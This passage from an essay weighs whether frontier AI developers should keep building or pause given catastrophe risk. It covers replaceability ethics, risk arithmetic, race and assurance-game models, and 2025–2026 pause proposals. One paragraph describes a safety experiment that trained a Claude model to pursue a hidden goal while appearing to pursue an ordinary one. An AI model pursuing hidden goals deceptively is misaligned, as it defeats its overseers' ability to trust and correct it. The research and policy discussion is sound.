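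The complaint about weakened commitments mainly concerns the February 2026 revision of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which dropped the company's promise to hold back on its own if certain protections were missing. According to Exame, Anthropic's reason was that developers with weaker protections could set the pace if it alone stopped. Philosophers debated this kind of reasoning long before language models existed.

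### "Someone else would do it anyway"

Elon Musk gave a blunt version of the argument in June 2025. He said he had been dragging his feet on AI until he realised that "it's happening whether I do it or not", which left him to choose between being a spectator and being a participant. Soares and Yudkowsky, who quote him, describe how employees can reason the same way. An OpenAI researcher who sees the danger may think that OpenAI would carry on without her, and Google without OpenAI, so resigning would cost her a very large salary without saving anyone.

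Bernard Williams examined this reasoning in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973), an attack on the theory that the right act is always the one with the best consequences. He imagined George, a newly qualified chemist in poor health who cannot find work. George has small children, and the strain of living on his wife's earnings is harming the family. An older colleague offers to get him a decently paid job in a laboratory that researches chemical and biological weapons. George opposes such weapons and says he cannot accept. The colleague answers that the laboratory will continue without George, and that the job will go to another young chemist who has no scruples and will pursue the research with much more zeal. He admits that he wants George to take the job partly because this rival alarms him.

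A utilitarian would say George should take the job, because his family would be better off and the weapons would arrive more slowly. Williams thought this answer was wrong, and that the ease of reaching it was a symptom of what was wrong with utilitarianism. Under that theory, a person is as responsible for what he fails to prevent as for what he does. Williams replied that each of us is specially responsible for what we ourselves do. George's opposition to these weapons is one of the commitments that make him who he is. Williams argued that requiring him to set it aside because of what some other chemist would do threatens his integrity, because it treats him as a channel for other people's plans.

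Williams did not think integrity always takes priority. In a companion case, a traveller named Jim comes upon soldiers about to shoot twenty captives, and their captain offers to free nineteen if Jim will shoot one himself. Williams accepted that Jim probably should, but insisted that the decision was not obvious.

Jonathan Glover took up the same excuse in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975), with more sympathy for judging acts by their results. He distinguished two meanings of the phrase, one of which is that a person's own share of a harm is too small to matter. To counter this, he imagined a hundred bandits raiding a village where a hundred people each have a bowl of a hundred beans for lunch. If every bandit takes one villager's lunch, each has plainly harmed somebody. If every bandit instead takes one bean from every bowl, no villager could notice the loss of a single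 bean, yet all of them go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for his fraction of the total. An engineer who is one of several thousand working on a model therefore can't excuse herself by saying that she sped it up by only a day.

At other times people mean that someone else would do the same harm in their place. Dividing up the beans doesn't answer this excuse, because if another bandit would have taken the same beans, the villagers are no hungrier than they would have been anyway. Glover thought the excuse could sometimes succeed, but less often than people claim, because acts have side effects. Joining in makes it easier for others to join, and refusing in public may lead others to refuse. He also discussed the novelist Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's view that even if the lie comes into the world, a simple person can at least refuse to let it come through him. Glover was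 unwilling to let that attitude override outcomes.

William MacAskill argues in *Replaceability, Career Choice, and Making a Difference* (2014) that a person who takes a job in a harmful industry usually displaces another applicant, so the harm she adds is the difference between what she does and what the other applicant would have done. Derek Parfit argues in *Reasons and Persons* (1984) that an act that makes no difference by itself may still be wrong because it belongs to a set of acts that together harm people. On this view, if two gunmen shoot a man at the same moment and either bullet would have killed him, neither can excuse himself by saying that the man would have died anyway.

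Christopher Kutz built a theory of complicity on cases of this kind in *Complicity* (2000). One of his examples is the Allied bombing of Dresden, in which so many aircrew took part that no single airman's absence would have saved the city. Kutz held that people are accountable for what a group does when they intentionally take part in it, whether or not their own part made a difference. Chiara Lepora and Robert Goodin, in *On Complicity and Compromise* (2013), added that complicity comes in degrees and that good results can sometimes justify it. Their cases include aid agencies that fed some of the killers along with the other refugees in camps after the Rwandan genocide.

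People in AI have faced choices like George's and decided both ways. The blogger thezvi, in *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, quotes Robert O'Callahan, who resigned from Google because his team was designing chips to make AI much faster and cheaper and he thought progress was already too fast. Google can presumably replace him. Joe Carlsmith instead left the grant-maker Open Philanthropy for Anthropic, to help design Claude's character. On Lepora and Goodin's view, the two jobs would differ morally even if both companies were doing wrong, because faster chips contribute more directly to the danger than work on how a model behaves.

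### What the moral objection has to assume

Suppose first that only outcomes count. Let *p* be the chance of catastrophe if a company keeps building and *q* the chance if it stops. Leaving other costs and benefits aside, the company should keep building whenever *p* is lower than *q*, whether *p* is 1% or 25%. The comparisons with bridges and aircraft don't affect this conclusion, because they show only that *p* is horrifying. By the same reasoning, George should take the job. A critic who reasons this way has to show that the company's exit would lower the risk.

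There are arguments for that. George takes a job that someone was bound to take, whereas Anthropic added a competitor to the race when its founders left OpenAI in 2021. The commentator Liron Shapira suspects a side effect of the kind Glover described. In a debate that Albergotti reported, Shapira accused Anthropic of "tractability washing", by which he seems to mean making an unsolved problem look manageable by working on it in public. But these are claims about cause and effect, and they don't follow from the fact that it is wrong to gamble with people's lives.

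The critic can instead appeal to special responsibility. On Williams's view, a company might be wrong to build something it expects to be lethal even if a rival would build it less carefully, because the company itself would then have caused the deaths. The critic needs this premise whenever they argue that a developer should stop regardless of what others will do. Many people accept the premise in ordinary life, where hardly anyone thinks a shopkeeper may sell poison to a murderer because the shop next door also sells it.

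The premise fits George better than a company, however. George gives up a salary to avoid taking part in work he objects to, and he and his family bear most of the consequences. If a careful developer really did lower the risk by staying, people all over the world would die because it left on principle, and they might reasonably wish it had stayed. Williams let integrity yield in Jim's case to save nineteen people, so it is hard to see how integrity could justify leaving when millions of lives are at stake. Considerations of consent also begin to favor staying, since people who have no say in whether anyone builds superintelligence could still prefer the builder who is less likely to kill them.

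But a company has less excuse than George in one respect. He would be a junior accomplice in a laboratory that other people run. A frontier developer runs its own laboratory, hires the staff and raises the money, so it would be a principal in any wrong that results.

### The reply that the risk depends on the builder

Developers answer that critics treat a 10% or 25% risk as a fixed property of AI, when the risk depends on who builds it and how. Coxon said Anthropic's staff believe that nobody else would act responsibly. According to Fortune (2026), this belief leads them to think they have the best chance of working out how to build very powerful AI safely. After Coxon resigned, an Anthropic spokesperson claimed "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" and pointed to the company's tests for dangerous abilities in cybersecurity and biology, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts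 ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*.

The company has also long held that safety research needs advanced models. Vox's *The $1 billion gamble to ensure AI doesn’t destroy humanity* described an example in 2023. Hubinger's team was training a version of Claude to pursue a hidden goal, using the word "paperclip" as often as possible, while appearing to pursue an ordinary one. The team wanted to see whether standard training would remove the deception. That experiment requires an actual model, but it doesn't follow that the model must be the most powerful in the world or that the researchers' employer must sell one.

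If the reply is right about the facts, it defeats the version of the objection that counts only outcomes. It is a weaker answer to the complaint about consent, because the developer is still deciding for everyone and now also judges its own carefulness. Hao told Baggs and Goodall that AI leaders routinely cast themselves as the "good guys" who must continue or someone worse will take over. Altman wanted somebody other than Google to build AI first, and Anthropic's founders later left Altman's company over its direction. Each move produced another frontier developer. In *Morality* (1972), Williams compared this kind of pattern to Gresham's law, the rule that bad money drives out good, because the bad acts of bad people draw better people into acts they would otherwise condemn.

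Someone can accept that Anthropic is the more careful AI developer without being glad that it builds AI. Rob Miles, who makes videos about AI safety and argued against Shapira, thinks the company is well placed to handle the problem. He still wants it to approach governments differently, because "it would be better if none of us were progressing towards" superintelligence.

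## The view that stopping alone would leave the field to less careful developers

A company can believe its own warnings and keep building if it thinks less careful rivals would carry on without it. OpenAI started from a version of this reply in 2015, when Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Amodei later applied similar reasoning to OpenAI. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CEO Speaker Series With Dario Amodei of Anthropic*, an interview from early 2025, he recalled that OpenAI's founders had made "some claims" about building the technology in the right way. He and his future co-founders decided that its leaders weren't taking this seriously, and left at the end of 2020. He called the years since "almost a side-by-side experiment" in two ways of building AI.

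Anthropic's *Core views on AI safety* (2023) based its case for building AI mainly on the needs of safety research, and barely discussed what rivals would do in the company's absence. Andy Matuschak found this unpersuasive in his published notes on the document, *Anthropic*. He complained that it left out the incentives that would push founders, funders and staff to go faster, and how Anthropic's actions would affect other laboratories.

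By 2026 the argument centred on rival developers. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) described a "collective action problem", in which the danger to the world depends on what every developer does. It argued that a company that paused alone would let rivals with weaker protections set the pace and would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen but looked likely enough to prepare for.

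That autumn, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) said that not building AI would either deprive people of its benefits or leave it to authoritarian powers, while building it too fast would be reckless, so he wanted a "middle way". In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he called stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he still wanted to slow it down.

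### What the reply claims

The replaceability argument is that someone else would do the same work, perhaps less carefully, which is what George the chemist heard from his older colleague. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz found this argument in Amodei's January 2026 essay and summarised him as "saying flat out that others will go ahead regardless." That claim alone shows only that leaving would be futile, and the argument that leaving would do harm also requires Anthropic to be more careful than whoever would take its place.

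Anthropic argued in 2023 that safety research needs large models, partly because many of the worst problems might appear only in systems close to human ability. Some safety methods also work only on large models, it said, such as debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a person judge an answer, and researchers need to see how these methods change as models grow. Anthropic also expected that if future models turn out to be very dangerous, only work on large models could produce convincing evidence of the danger. Using another company's model over the internet wouldn't be enough, because researchers have to examine a model's internals and retrain it. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, told Vox in 2023 that safety research was "very, very bottlenecked" by the need for experiments on frontier models.

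This research is tied to a business because training at the frontier costs billions of dollars, which Anthropic raises by promising and selling products. Vox remarked that it is rather self-serving for a company to conclude that it must raise billions for the sake of safety. In September 2026, Amodei weakened the case for training ever stronger models by calling current ones "an almost endless gold mine of insight" into how to build AI well and what can go wrong. If so, researchers could work for a long time on the models they already have.

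Anthropic hopes to influence its rivals through a "race to the top". Amodei describes three ways this could work. Other companies can adopt safety techniques that Anthropic publishes, the public can use Anthropic's risk reports to oversee the industry better, and good practices attract recruits whom rivals also want. He asks people who accept a job because of some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies become much more interested in the practice, and customers and journalists sometimes have the same effect.

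Amodei says his strategy doesn't mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. The distinction is useful because a company can lower the total risk either by building the most important system itself or by making its rivals more careful, and it can do the second without winning the race. He admits that his strategy works to some extent for a company that is behind, but says a leader has more influence over the others. He also admits that being ahead speeds up the whole field.

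In 2023 Anthropic gave more weight to that drawback. It had trained its first Claude in the spring of 2022 and kept it for safety research. It began to release Claude once the gap with the best public models had narrowed. It also avoided publishing most of its work on making models more capable. By late 2026 Amodei was writing about giving up "substantial chunks of our commercial lead" for the sake of the mission, which implies that Anthropic had a commercial lead.

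Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company that races to superintelligence in order to race to the top draws others into both races. He thinks this isn't worth it, because even Anthropic's "top" is woefully inadequate. *Don't rely on a race to the top* argues that competition must be combined with "lifting up the floor", meaning minimum standards for everyone. A developer that competes for idealistic recruits may copy Anthropic, but one that doesn't care what those recruits think has much less reason to, and it may be the one that causes a disaster.

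Governments may also listen more to a frontier company. Joe Carlsmith (2025), in *Leaving Open Philanthropy going to Anthropic*, lists sharing credible evidence of danger and supporting appropriate regulation among the useful things AI companies are well placed to do. When Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, it recalled hoping that by the time models became highly capable, the world would see the dangers and governments would coordinate on safeguards. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it judged that some parts of this theory had worked out as it hoped, "but others have not."

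Amodei told CNN, according to NDTV's *Can AI Kill Humans?*, that if the industry went too slowly "the wrong people will be in charge of the technology." Anthropic's *2028 AI leadership* is more specific, arguing that democracies must lead in AI and must not make it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that a state can be authoritarian at home without threatening anyone abroad, and notes Amodei's own view that the Chinese people would suffer most from their government's AI. The objection has some merit, but a government with a large military lead might well behave differently from one without it.

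Amodei's argument about AI's benefits is partly personal. His father died of a disease that doctors learned to cure a few years later, and he himself survived an early-stage cancer that would have been untreatable fifty years ago. He thinks AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Any long halt would mean that more people die waiting for those cures.

The potential benefits of AI and the fear of authoritarian states give a single company little reason to keep developing it. If Anthropic closed tomorrow, OpenAI and Google would still be ahead of China, or trying to be, and would still be working on medicine. Both are arguments against a halt by all the democracies. They are also hard to reconcile with the claim that someone else would build the same systems at about the same time. If that claim is true, one company's departure would hardly delay the cures. If its departure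 would delay them much, its presence must be speeding up the dangers too.

### The reply as a calculation

The core of the reply is a claim about total risk, so it can be written as a sum. Suppose a careful developer can either keep building or leave quietly, and that a single decisive system will settle whether there is a catastrophe. Let

- *q* be the chance that the careful developer builds the decisive system,
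- *c* the risk of catastrophe if it does,
- *r* the risk if a rival does,
- *s* the amount by which its example lowers its rivals' risk, and
- *d* the risk that its presence adds by speeding everyone up.

If the developer leaves, a rival builds the decisive system and the risk is *r*. If it stays, the risk is *qc* + (1 − *q*)(*r* − *s*) + *d*. Subtracting the second from the first shows that staying lowers the total only if

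*q*(*r* − *c*) + (1 − *q*)*s* > *d*.

The argument for continuing depends on two possible benefits. The first is the benefit of a more careful developer building powerful AI first, multiplied by the chance that it does. The second is a "race to the top", in which the developer leads its rivals to take more care, and this matters only if one of those rivals gets there first. Together, these benefits have to outweigh the harm the developer causes by speeding up AI development.

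Nobody has measured these quantities, so the following numbers are only illustrative. Let *q* be 0.3, *r* 20%, *c* 15% and *s* 2 percentage points. The more careful builder then reduces the risk by 0.3 × 5 = 1.5 points, and the good example reduces it by 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 points. Staying therefore helps only if *d* is below 2.9 points. Even if the developer's presence speeds nobody up, the total risk is 17.1%.

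| Assumption | Staying helps only if *d* is below | Total risk if *d* = 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Starting figures | 2.9 points | 17.1% |
| Rivals learn nothing from its example (*s* = 0) | 1.5 points | 18.5% |
| It is no more careful than its rivals (*c* = 20%) | 1.4 points | 18.6% |
| It is certain to come first (*q* = 1) | 5.0 points | 15.0% |
| It is almost perfectly careful (*c* = 1%) | 7.1 points | 12.9% |

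If catastrophe means that everyone dies, a difference of 2.9 points comes to 232 million expected deaths, and a company that could prevent them by staying would have a strong reason to stay. The remaining 17.1% still comes to nearly 1.4 billion expected deaths, so the situation can be intolerable even if the reply is completely correct. The argument that a company makes things less bad answers the charge that it should leave, but it doesn't show that anyone should be building AI.

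Carlsmith thinks Anthropic does more good than harm in expectation, though he is less sure of this than he would like. He feels worse when he imagines AI development without it. But he also thinks the technology has a double-digit chance of destroying humanity's future, and that Anthropic itself might play an important role in that. He believes no private company should be in a position to impose such a risk, and that the benefits don't currently justify anyone building superintelligence. He would prefer to prevent everyone from building it until people understand far better how to do so safely.

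The sum supports his emphasis on everyone. With the starting figures, the developer's rivals account for 12.6 of the 17.1 points. The last row of the table shows that even a nearly flawless company leaves a risk of about one in eight, because it probably won't build the decisive system. A developer that takes its own reply seriously should therefore care at least as much about restraining its rivals as about its own safeguards.

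A comment on *When AI builds itself Anthropic Institute linkpost* considers the extreme cases. If a catastrophe is practically certain whoever builds the system, a company should drop out, because doing so can't make matters worse. In the terms used here, *r* and *c* are both close to 100% and the company's good example changes nothing, so the only effect of staying is the harm of speeding everyone up. Yudkowsky and Soares are near this extreme. They can agree with Amodei that rivals would continue and still reach the opposite conclusion, because he thinks careful work greatly reduces the danger and they don't.

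Every competitor can do the same calculation in its own favour. Suppose three companies each put their own risk at 15% and the others' at 20%. Each concludes that it should stay, although at least two of them must be wrong. Now suppose all three actually carry a risk of 20%, none learns from the others' example, and each adds a point by speeding up the field. Each expects that staying will lower the total risk by 1.9 points, but it raises the total by one. People who want to build something have an obvious reason to find their rivals careless, though Altman may have been right to distrust Google, or Anthropic's founders to distrust OpenAI.

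The calculation also assumes that the developer stops quietly. Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic, discussed a public exit in an interview that a comment on Carlsmith's post quotes at length. Speaking only for himself, he said he would want no part of a system that could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If he wasn't sure what the system wanted, his decision would depend on what a pause could achieve. An announcement that Anthropic was stopping because AI was unsafe might create the political will for serious regulation, or people might laugh at the "doomers" and carry on. In the calculation, if *d* were one point, staying would lower the risk by 1.9 points, so a public departure that frightened rivals or governments into lowering it by two points would be slightly better.

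### A model of the race

The calculation treats *r*, the rivals' risk, as given. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), researchers at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, tried to explain where such a risk comes from. They imagined *n* teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random level of capability between zero and a maximum, μ, and then chooses a level of safety between zero (no precautions) and one (complete safety). The team with the highest capability minus safety wins. The winner's safety level is the probability that its AI works as intended. If the AI doesn't, there is a disaster.

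A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and another team's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* stands for enmity. If *e* is 0, a team doesn't care who wins, and if *e* is 1, it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. The paper looks for the Nash equilibrium, the set of choices from which no team can gain by changing only its own.

In the simplest case, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. All the teams then choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/*n*. If one team cuts its safety by a tiny amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning rather than losing is worth the safety level times *e*, so the team gains ε × safety × *e*/μ. It also loses ε/*n*, because it wins with probability 1/*n* and disaster is then more likely by ε. At equilibrium the gain and loss are equal, which gives a safety level of μ/(*en*), up to a maximum of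 one. The probability of disaster is therefore 1 − μ/(*en*), or zero if μ is at least *en*.

When μ = 1, dropping every precaution is worth as much as the largest possible advantage in capability. At this value, with full enmity, the probability of disaster is 50% for two teams, 67% for three, and 80% for five. If enmity falls to 0.5, the probability is zero for two teams and 60% for five. Raising μ also lowers the danger, because cutting corners then gains a team less compared with skill.

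In this example, with two teams, full enmity and μ still at 1, the probability of disaster rises from 50% to 67% if each team knows its own capability. It is also 67% if both teams know both capabilities. A team that knows it is behind has a reason to take more risk, and a team that sees a rival close behind has a reason to cut its precautions.

Adding teams can make the race safer when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters a great deal. In that case, only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win in a large field. With enmity at 0.5 and μ at 6, the formula gives a disaster probability of about 2.1% for two teams and 0.5% for five.

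Both sides can use this model. Developers can point out that precautions directly lower a team's score, so a team that keeps them while others drop theirs will usually lose. Critics can answer that Anthropic joined the race as an additional team, which in most versions of the model increases the danger. The model can't be used to settle the disagreement, because all its teams have the same goals and respond to incentives in the same way. No team values safety more than the others or can influence them by example.

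The paper also treats safety purely as a handicap. A commenter in a discussion of it, *AI arms race*, pointed out that teams might need some kinds of safety for their systems to work at all. Customers don't want a program that ignores instructions or deletes their files, so some of what makes AI safe also helps it sell. That would weaken the incentive to neglect safety, although a system could be reliable enough to sell and still be dangerous in the rare situations that matter most.

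The model's treatment of enmity counts more heavily against the developers' position. Someone who says that an authoritarian state must not get powerful AI first is describing high enmity, or a high value of *e*. The fear may be justified, but in the model it makes every team that shares it less careful. Armstrong and colleagues suggested building trust between nations, sharing discoveries, merging projects and agreeing on common aims. Amodei's own plan seeks cooperation with China on safety, which would reduce enmity, but keeps the export controls that deny it advanced chips, which might increase it.

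### The charge of circularity

Parmy Olson, a technology columnist for Bloomberg Opinion, accuses Anthropic of "unfalsifiable circular logic" in a September 2026 column that Mint carried. The company warns that self-improving AI could be catastrophic, but also that slowing down could let the least cautious developers catch up and leave everyone less safe. The danger becomes a reason to keep building, and greater danger seems to be a reason to build faster. Olson asks why an "intelligence explosion", a sudden leap in ability as AI improves itself, would be safer if it began at Anthropic. Amodei has spoken of leading the industry to "pull the ecosystem along with us", but she says he doesn't explain how racing harder would help. She concludes that perhaps nothing can make the company stop under that logic.

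Strictly speaking, an argument is circular if it assumes its own conclusion, and the argument for staying need not do so. The best answer to Olson is that the decision to stay depends on claims that could be false. Anthropic might be no more careful than its rivals, they might ignore its example, or its presence might do more harm by speeding them up than it does good. Any of these would weaken the case for staying, and the last would defeat it. Greater danger also doesn't automatically favour building. If it raises the risk from Anthropic's systems as much as the risk from everyone else's, the advantage of having Anthropic in the race stays the same, and if nobody can control such systems, the advantage disappears.

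Anthropic has also named conditions under which it would change course, contradicting the idea that nothing could make it stop. In 2023 it described a pessimistic scenario in which AI safety is essentially unsolvable, and said its job would then be to gather evidence and "sound the alarm" so that the world could prevent the development of dangerous AI. In a slightly less hopeless scenario, it might argue for halting progress while safety research continued. In November 2026 Amodei wrote that he believed people could build AI safely, and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop."

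Amodei's condition for stopping is a weak test because he didn't specify what evidence would change his mind, and the people who would judge that evidence run the company. It is also narrower than the argument requires. He promises to stop if nobody can build AI safely, but the case for staying would fail much earlier, as soon as Anthropic's presence added more risk than it removed. Anthropic wrote in 2023 that the most pessimistic scenarios might look like optimistic ones until very powerful systems exist, so it should act as though it might be in a pessimistic scenario unless it had sufficient evidence that it wasn't. A company that followed this rule strictly would need that evidence before it trained a much stronger model, and couldn't rely on warning signs afterwards.

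Olson's charge is more convincing when applied to the industry as a whole. Anthropic continues because OpenAI would, OpenAI can continue because Google would, and American companies together can point to China. Each may be right about the others, but each company's willingness to continue gives the others a reason to do the same. One company can't break this cycle by estimating the risks more honestly, because it still has to account for its rivals' willingness to continue. A binding agreement could break it, since the rivals would no longer carry on if one of them stopped. In September Amodei proposed that companies in democratic countries coordinate limits on unchecked progress, and acknowledged that some forms of coordination would need government support to be legal.

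## The view that developers should stop or slow together

A developer that keeps building only because its rivals would carry on without it should want an agreement that stops the rivals too. Critics can therefore make a narrower demand than "shut it down". They can accept that stopping alone might do nothing, or even do harm, and still ask the developer to offer to stop if its rivals do, and to work to make such an agreement possible.

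Most of the usual reasons for continuing don't answer this demand. If every frontier developer stops, none of them gets ahead, including the careless ones. Authoritarian governments don't gain an advantage either, provided the halt also binds their companies. A developer could still argue that a halt would delay cures for diseases, but if it expects a 10 or 25% chance of catastrophe, it has to weigh the delay against that risk. It could also argue that rivals would cheat, but that is a reason to look for ways to detect cheating.

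### Two games

*AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (Axios, July 2026) described the industry as caught in "the classic prisoner's dilemma", because everyone may be safer slowing down together but whoever slows down alone risks defeat. That description also fits a different game, in which cooperation is much easier.

Suppose two developers can each stop or race, and each ranks the four possible results from 4 (best) to 1 (worst). The numbers show only the order of preference.

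| Result for a developer | Prisoner's dilemma | Assurance game |
|---|---|---|
| It races and its rival stops | 4 | 3 |
| Both stop | 3 | 4 |
| Both race | 2 | 2 |
| It stops and its rival races | 1 | 1 |

In the prisoner's dilemma, a developer whose rival stops gets a payoff of 4 by racing and 3 by stopping. If the rival races, the developer gets 2 by racing and 1 by stopping. Racing is best whatever the rival does, so both developers race and get 2, although each would get 3 if both stopped. Promising to stop doesn't help, because each does better by breaking the promise. An agreement therefore needs somebody to punish whichever developer breaks it.

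The assurance game swaps the top two results. A developer still races if its rival races, but prefers to stop if it is sure the rival will stop. Game theorists also call this a stag hunt, after two hunters who can catch a stag together but who each settle for a rabbit if they doubt the other will help.

A developer that expects the winner to get rich and powerful is in the prisoner's dilemma. One that thinks the winner may die along with everyone else could be in the assurance game. *The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a post by a philosophy teacher on the discussion site LessWrong, works out where the change happens. Let *W* be the value of winning, *D* the cost of doom, and *p* the chance that the winner's system causes doom, and give a joint halt a value of zero. Racing alone is then worth (1 − *p*)*W* − *pD*, which is worse than a joint halt if

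*p* > *W*/(*W* + *D*).

If doom is as bad as winning is good, the threshold is 50%. It falls to 10% if doom is 9 times as bad, and to 1% if doom is 99 times as bad. The formula leaves out the harm of losing to China or anyone else, because a developer can't lose a race to a rival that has also stopped.

At 10%, the low end of Amodei's range, he is in the assurance game if he thinks doom is more than nine times as bad as winning is good. At 25%, he need only think it more than three times as bad. The comparison is rough because his figures cover some disasters short of extinction. A commenter on the post pointed out that some people might value winning enormously, since an executive who expects superintelligence to cure ageing could see winning as the difference between dying and living more or less forever. Such a person might race even at a fairly high *p*.

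How sure a developer has to be that its rival has stopped also depends on *p*. Suppose doom is nine times as bad as winning is good, losing is as bad as winning is good, and each developer has an even chance if both race. Let *s* be the chance that the rival has stopped. If it has, stopping rather than racing gains 9*p* − (1 − *p*). If it hasn't, stopping loses 1 − *p*, because the developer gives up its even chance of winning in the cases where the system stays under control. Stopping is better if *s* is above (1 − *p*)/(9*p*).

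| Chance that the winner's system causes doom | The developer should stop if it thinks the chance its rival has stopped is above |
|---|---|
| 5% | It should race regardless |
| 11% | 90% |
| 15% | 63% |
| 20% | 44% |
| 25% | 33% |

A more frightened developer needs less reassurance that its rival will stop, but it still needs some, and it must also reassure the rival, which is making the same calculation. A developer in a prisoner's dilemma would like to inspect its rivals and avoid inspection itself, but in an assurance game it gains by letting them inspect it, because they will stop only if they are confident that it has stopped. Someone who sincerely fears that the winner may die should therefore work on verification, including of his own company.

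A developer's support for a joint halt is useful evidence of sincerity but not proof. In the prisoner's dilemma, both developers prefer a joint halt to a joint race, so a developer that doesn't fear AI's risks might still welcome a halt that somebody else enforces. According to The Indian Express (2026), the AI researcher Eli David suspects this of OpenAI and Anthropic. He claims that both are losing money and that a slowdown would let them spend less on training.

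### Katja Grace's case against assuming an arms race

Much of this reasoning goes back to Katja Grace of AI Impacts, a research group that studies the future of AI. In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Grace (2022) complained that people who feared extinction would happily spend a decade trying to design a perfectly good superintelligence but dismissed slowing down as too ambitious. She thought this was partly because they assumed they were in an arms race.

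In her version of an arms race, building weapons costs one unit, and the player with more weapons takes everything the other has, worth ten units. Building alone therefore gains nine, and it is always better to build. She then changed the rules so that any building destroys everything. A player who builds now loses eleven, so no player has a reason to build just because others do.

Few people are that pessimistic, so Grace also considered a game with a 50% chance of destruction if anybody builds. Neither player loses anything if both abstain, and each has an expected loss of six units if both build. If only one builds, the builder's expected loss is one unit and the other player's is ten. These payoffs make it the assurance game. With the same stakes, the game is an ordinary arms race if the chance of destruction is below 45%, and above 90% a player does better to abstain even if the other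 builds. Grace stressed that she had made the stakes up and that extinction is far worse than ten times the cost of building AI.

Grace also tried a more elaborate model, in which two players divide their effort between safety and capability. In one example, unaligned AI had only a 7% chance of causing doom, and one player was racing with no attention to safety. The other player's best reply was to put everything into safety rather than race too, even though this cut its chance of coming first from 50% to zero, because half of its safety work also protected the rival's system. The answer would change if the rival ignored that research, and she concluded only that it is far from obvious whether a player should speed up.

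She didn't think coordination required a world government. Biologists agreed to a moratorium on early recombinant DNA research, and countries with very different cultures have mostly avoided human cloning without a treaty between them. People everywhere avoid eating sand because almost nobody wants to eat it. If superintelligence is likely to kill whoever builds it, she argued, spreading good information might do much to keep people from building it. But AI, unlike eating sand, brings in $65 billion a year. Each model on the way to superintelligence has been profitable, and a company may not be able to tell which model will be the first it shouldn't build.

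In *AI as a Trojan horse race*, Grace (2026) returned to the point that people can race even when their situation doesn't reward it. She imagined cities hurrying to drag wooden horses through their own gates before their enemies do, without knowing whether the horses contain treasure or soldiers. Seeing a neighbour pull one in is a poor reason to want the biggest. The image leaves out the risk, present with AI, that the soldiers in a neighbour's horse might destroy every city, so a city that refuses its own horse still has to persuade the others to refuse theirs.

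### Offers to slow down

In September 2025, while Guido Reichstadter was on hunger strike outside Anthropic's offices, former AI safety researcher Michaël Trazzi began another outside Google DeepMind in London. In his opening statement, reproduced in *Hunger strike #2, this time in front of DeepMind* (Remmelt, 2025), Trazzi asked Demis Hassabis to say publicly that DeepMind would halt frontier development if all the other major AI companies agreed to do the same. A later open letter specified that this included companies in China as well as the West.

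Trazzi told Waite (2025), in *Meet the protesters staging a hunger strike to prevent AI ‘catastrophe’*, that he had looked for a request that Hassabis might grant within a couple of weeks and that would improve the world. Denys Sheremet, who joined Trazzi on the third day, said of the extinction statement Hassabis had signed: "I think it's important that if you say something like that, your actions match."

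Hassabis came close to granting the request four months later, at Davos in January 2026. Emily Chang of Bloomberg asked whether he would advocate a pause if all the other big companies were willing. "I think so," he said, and described his old dream of an international laboratory, like the physics centre CERN, where the best researchers would take the final steps together. He added that a pause by one company, one country or even the whole West would be no use unless the world agreed on at least some minimum standards. *Hassabis on the future of AI* (New Savanna, 2026) quotes the writer Robert Wright, who called this "a pretty easy thing to say" because nobody expected the other companies to agree soon. Hassabis also said only what he would advocate, and did not commit DeepMind to a pause.

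On 4 June, Anthropic's research institute warned about recursive self-improvement in *When AI builds itself* and said the world should have the option to slow or pause frontier development. It added that if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause." A credible pause would need several well-funded laboratories in several countries to stop under the same conditions and check on one another. They would also have to agree on what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides.

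A day earlier, OpenAI had published its own view, which The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) contrasted with Anthropic's. OpenAI wanted the rules to come from "democratic governments — not private companies acting alone." The two positions are compatible, because a government could require the halt that Anthropic said it would join. *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026), from Fudan University in Shanghai, noted that Anthropic had reportedly filed for its share sale only days before making the offer. The offer will do little to assure Chinese developers if they read it as a commercial manoeuvre.

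In July, Hassabis proposed a standards body within the US government, modelled on FINRA, through which American stockbrokers regulate themselves. Companies would at first volunteer their models for review up to 30 days before release. If serious risks emerged, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the frontier laboratories, according to Semafor's *DeepMind's Hassabis calls for AI government oversight*.

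Employees of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta took up the idea at the end of that month in a letter called *Pacing the Frontier*. It had 1,134 signatures when it appeared, according to The Next Web's *1,134 AI insiders just asked Washington for a way to slow AI*, and soon had more than 1,200. Amodei signed, and Altman said OpenAI had helped shape the wording. The signatories wrote that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" (quoted in Fortune, 2026) and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. They did not ask for a stop or a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* pointed out. Some wanted more than the letter requested, including Leo Gao of OpenAI, who compared the coming "intelligence explosion" to a runaway nuclear chain reaction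 and said that surviving it meant coordinating to slow the race.

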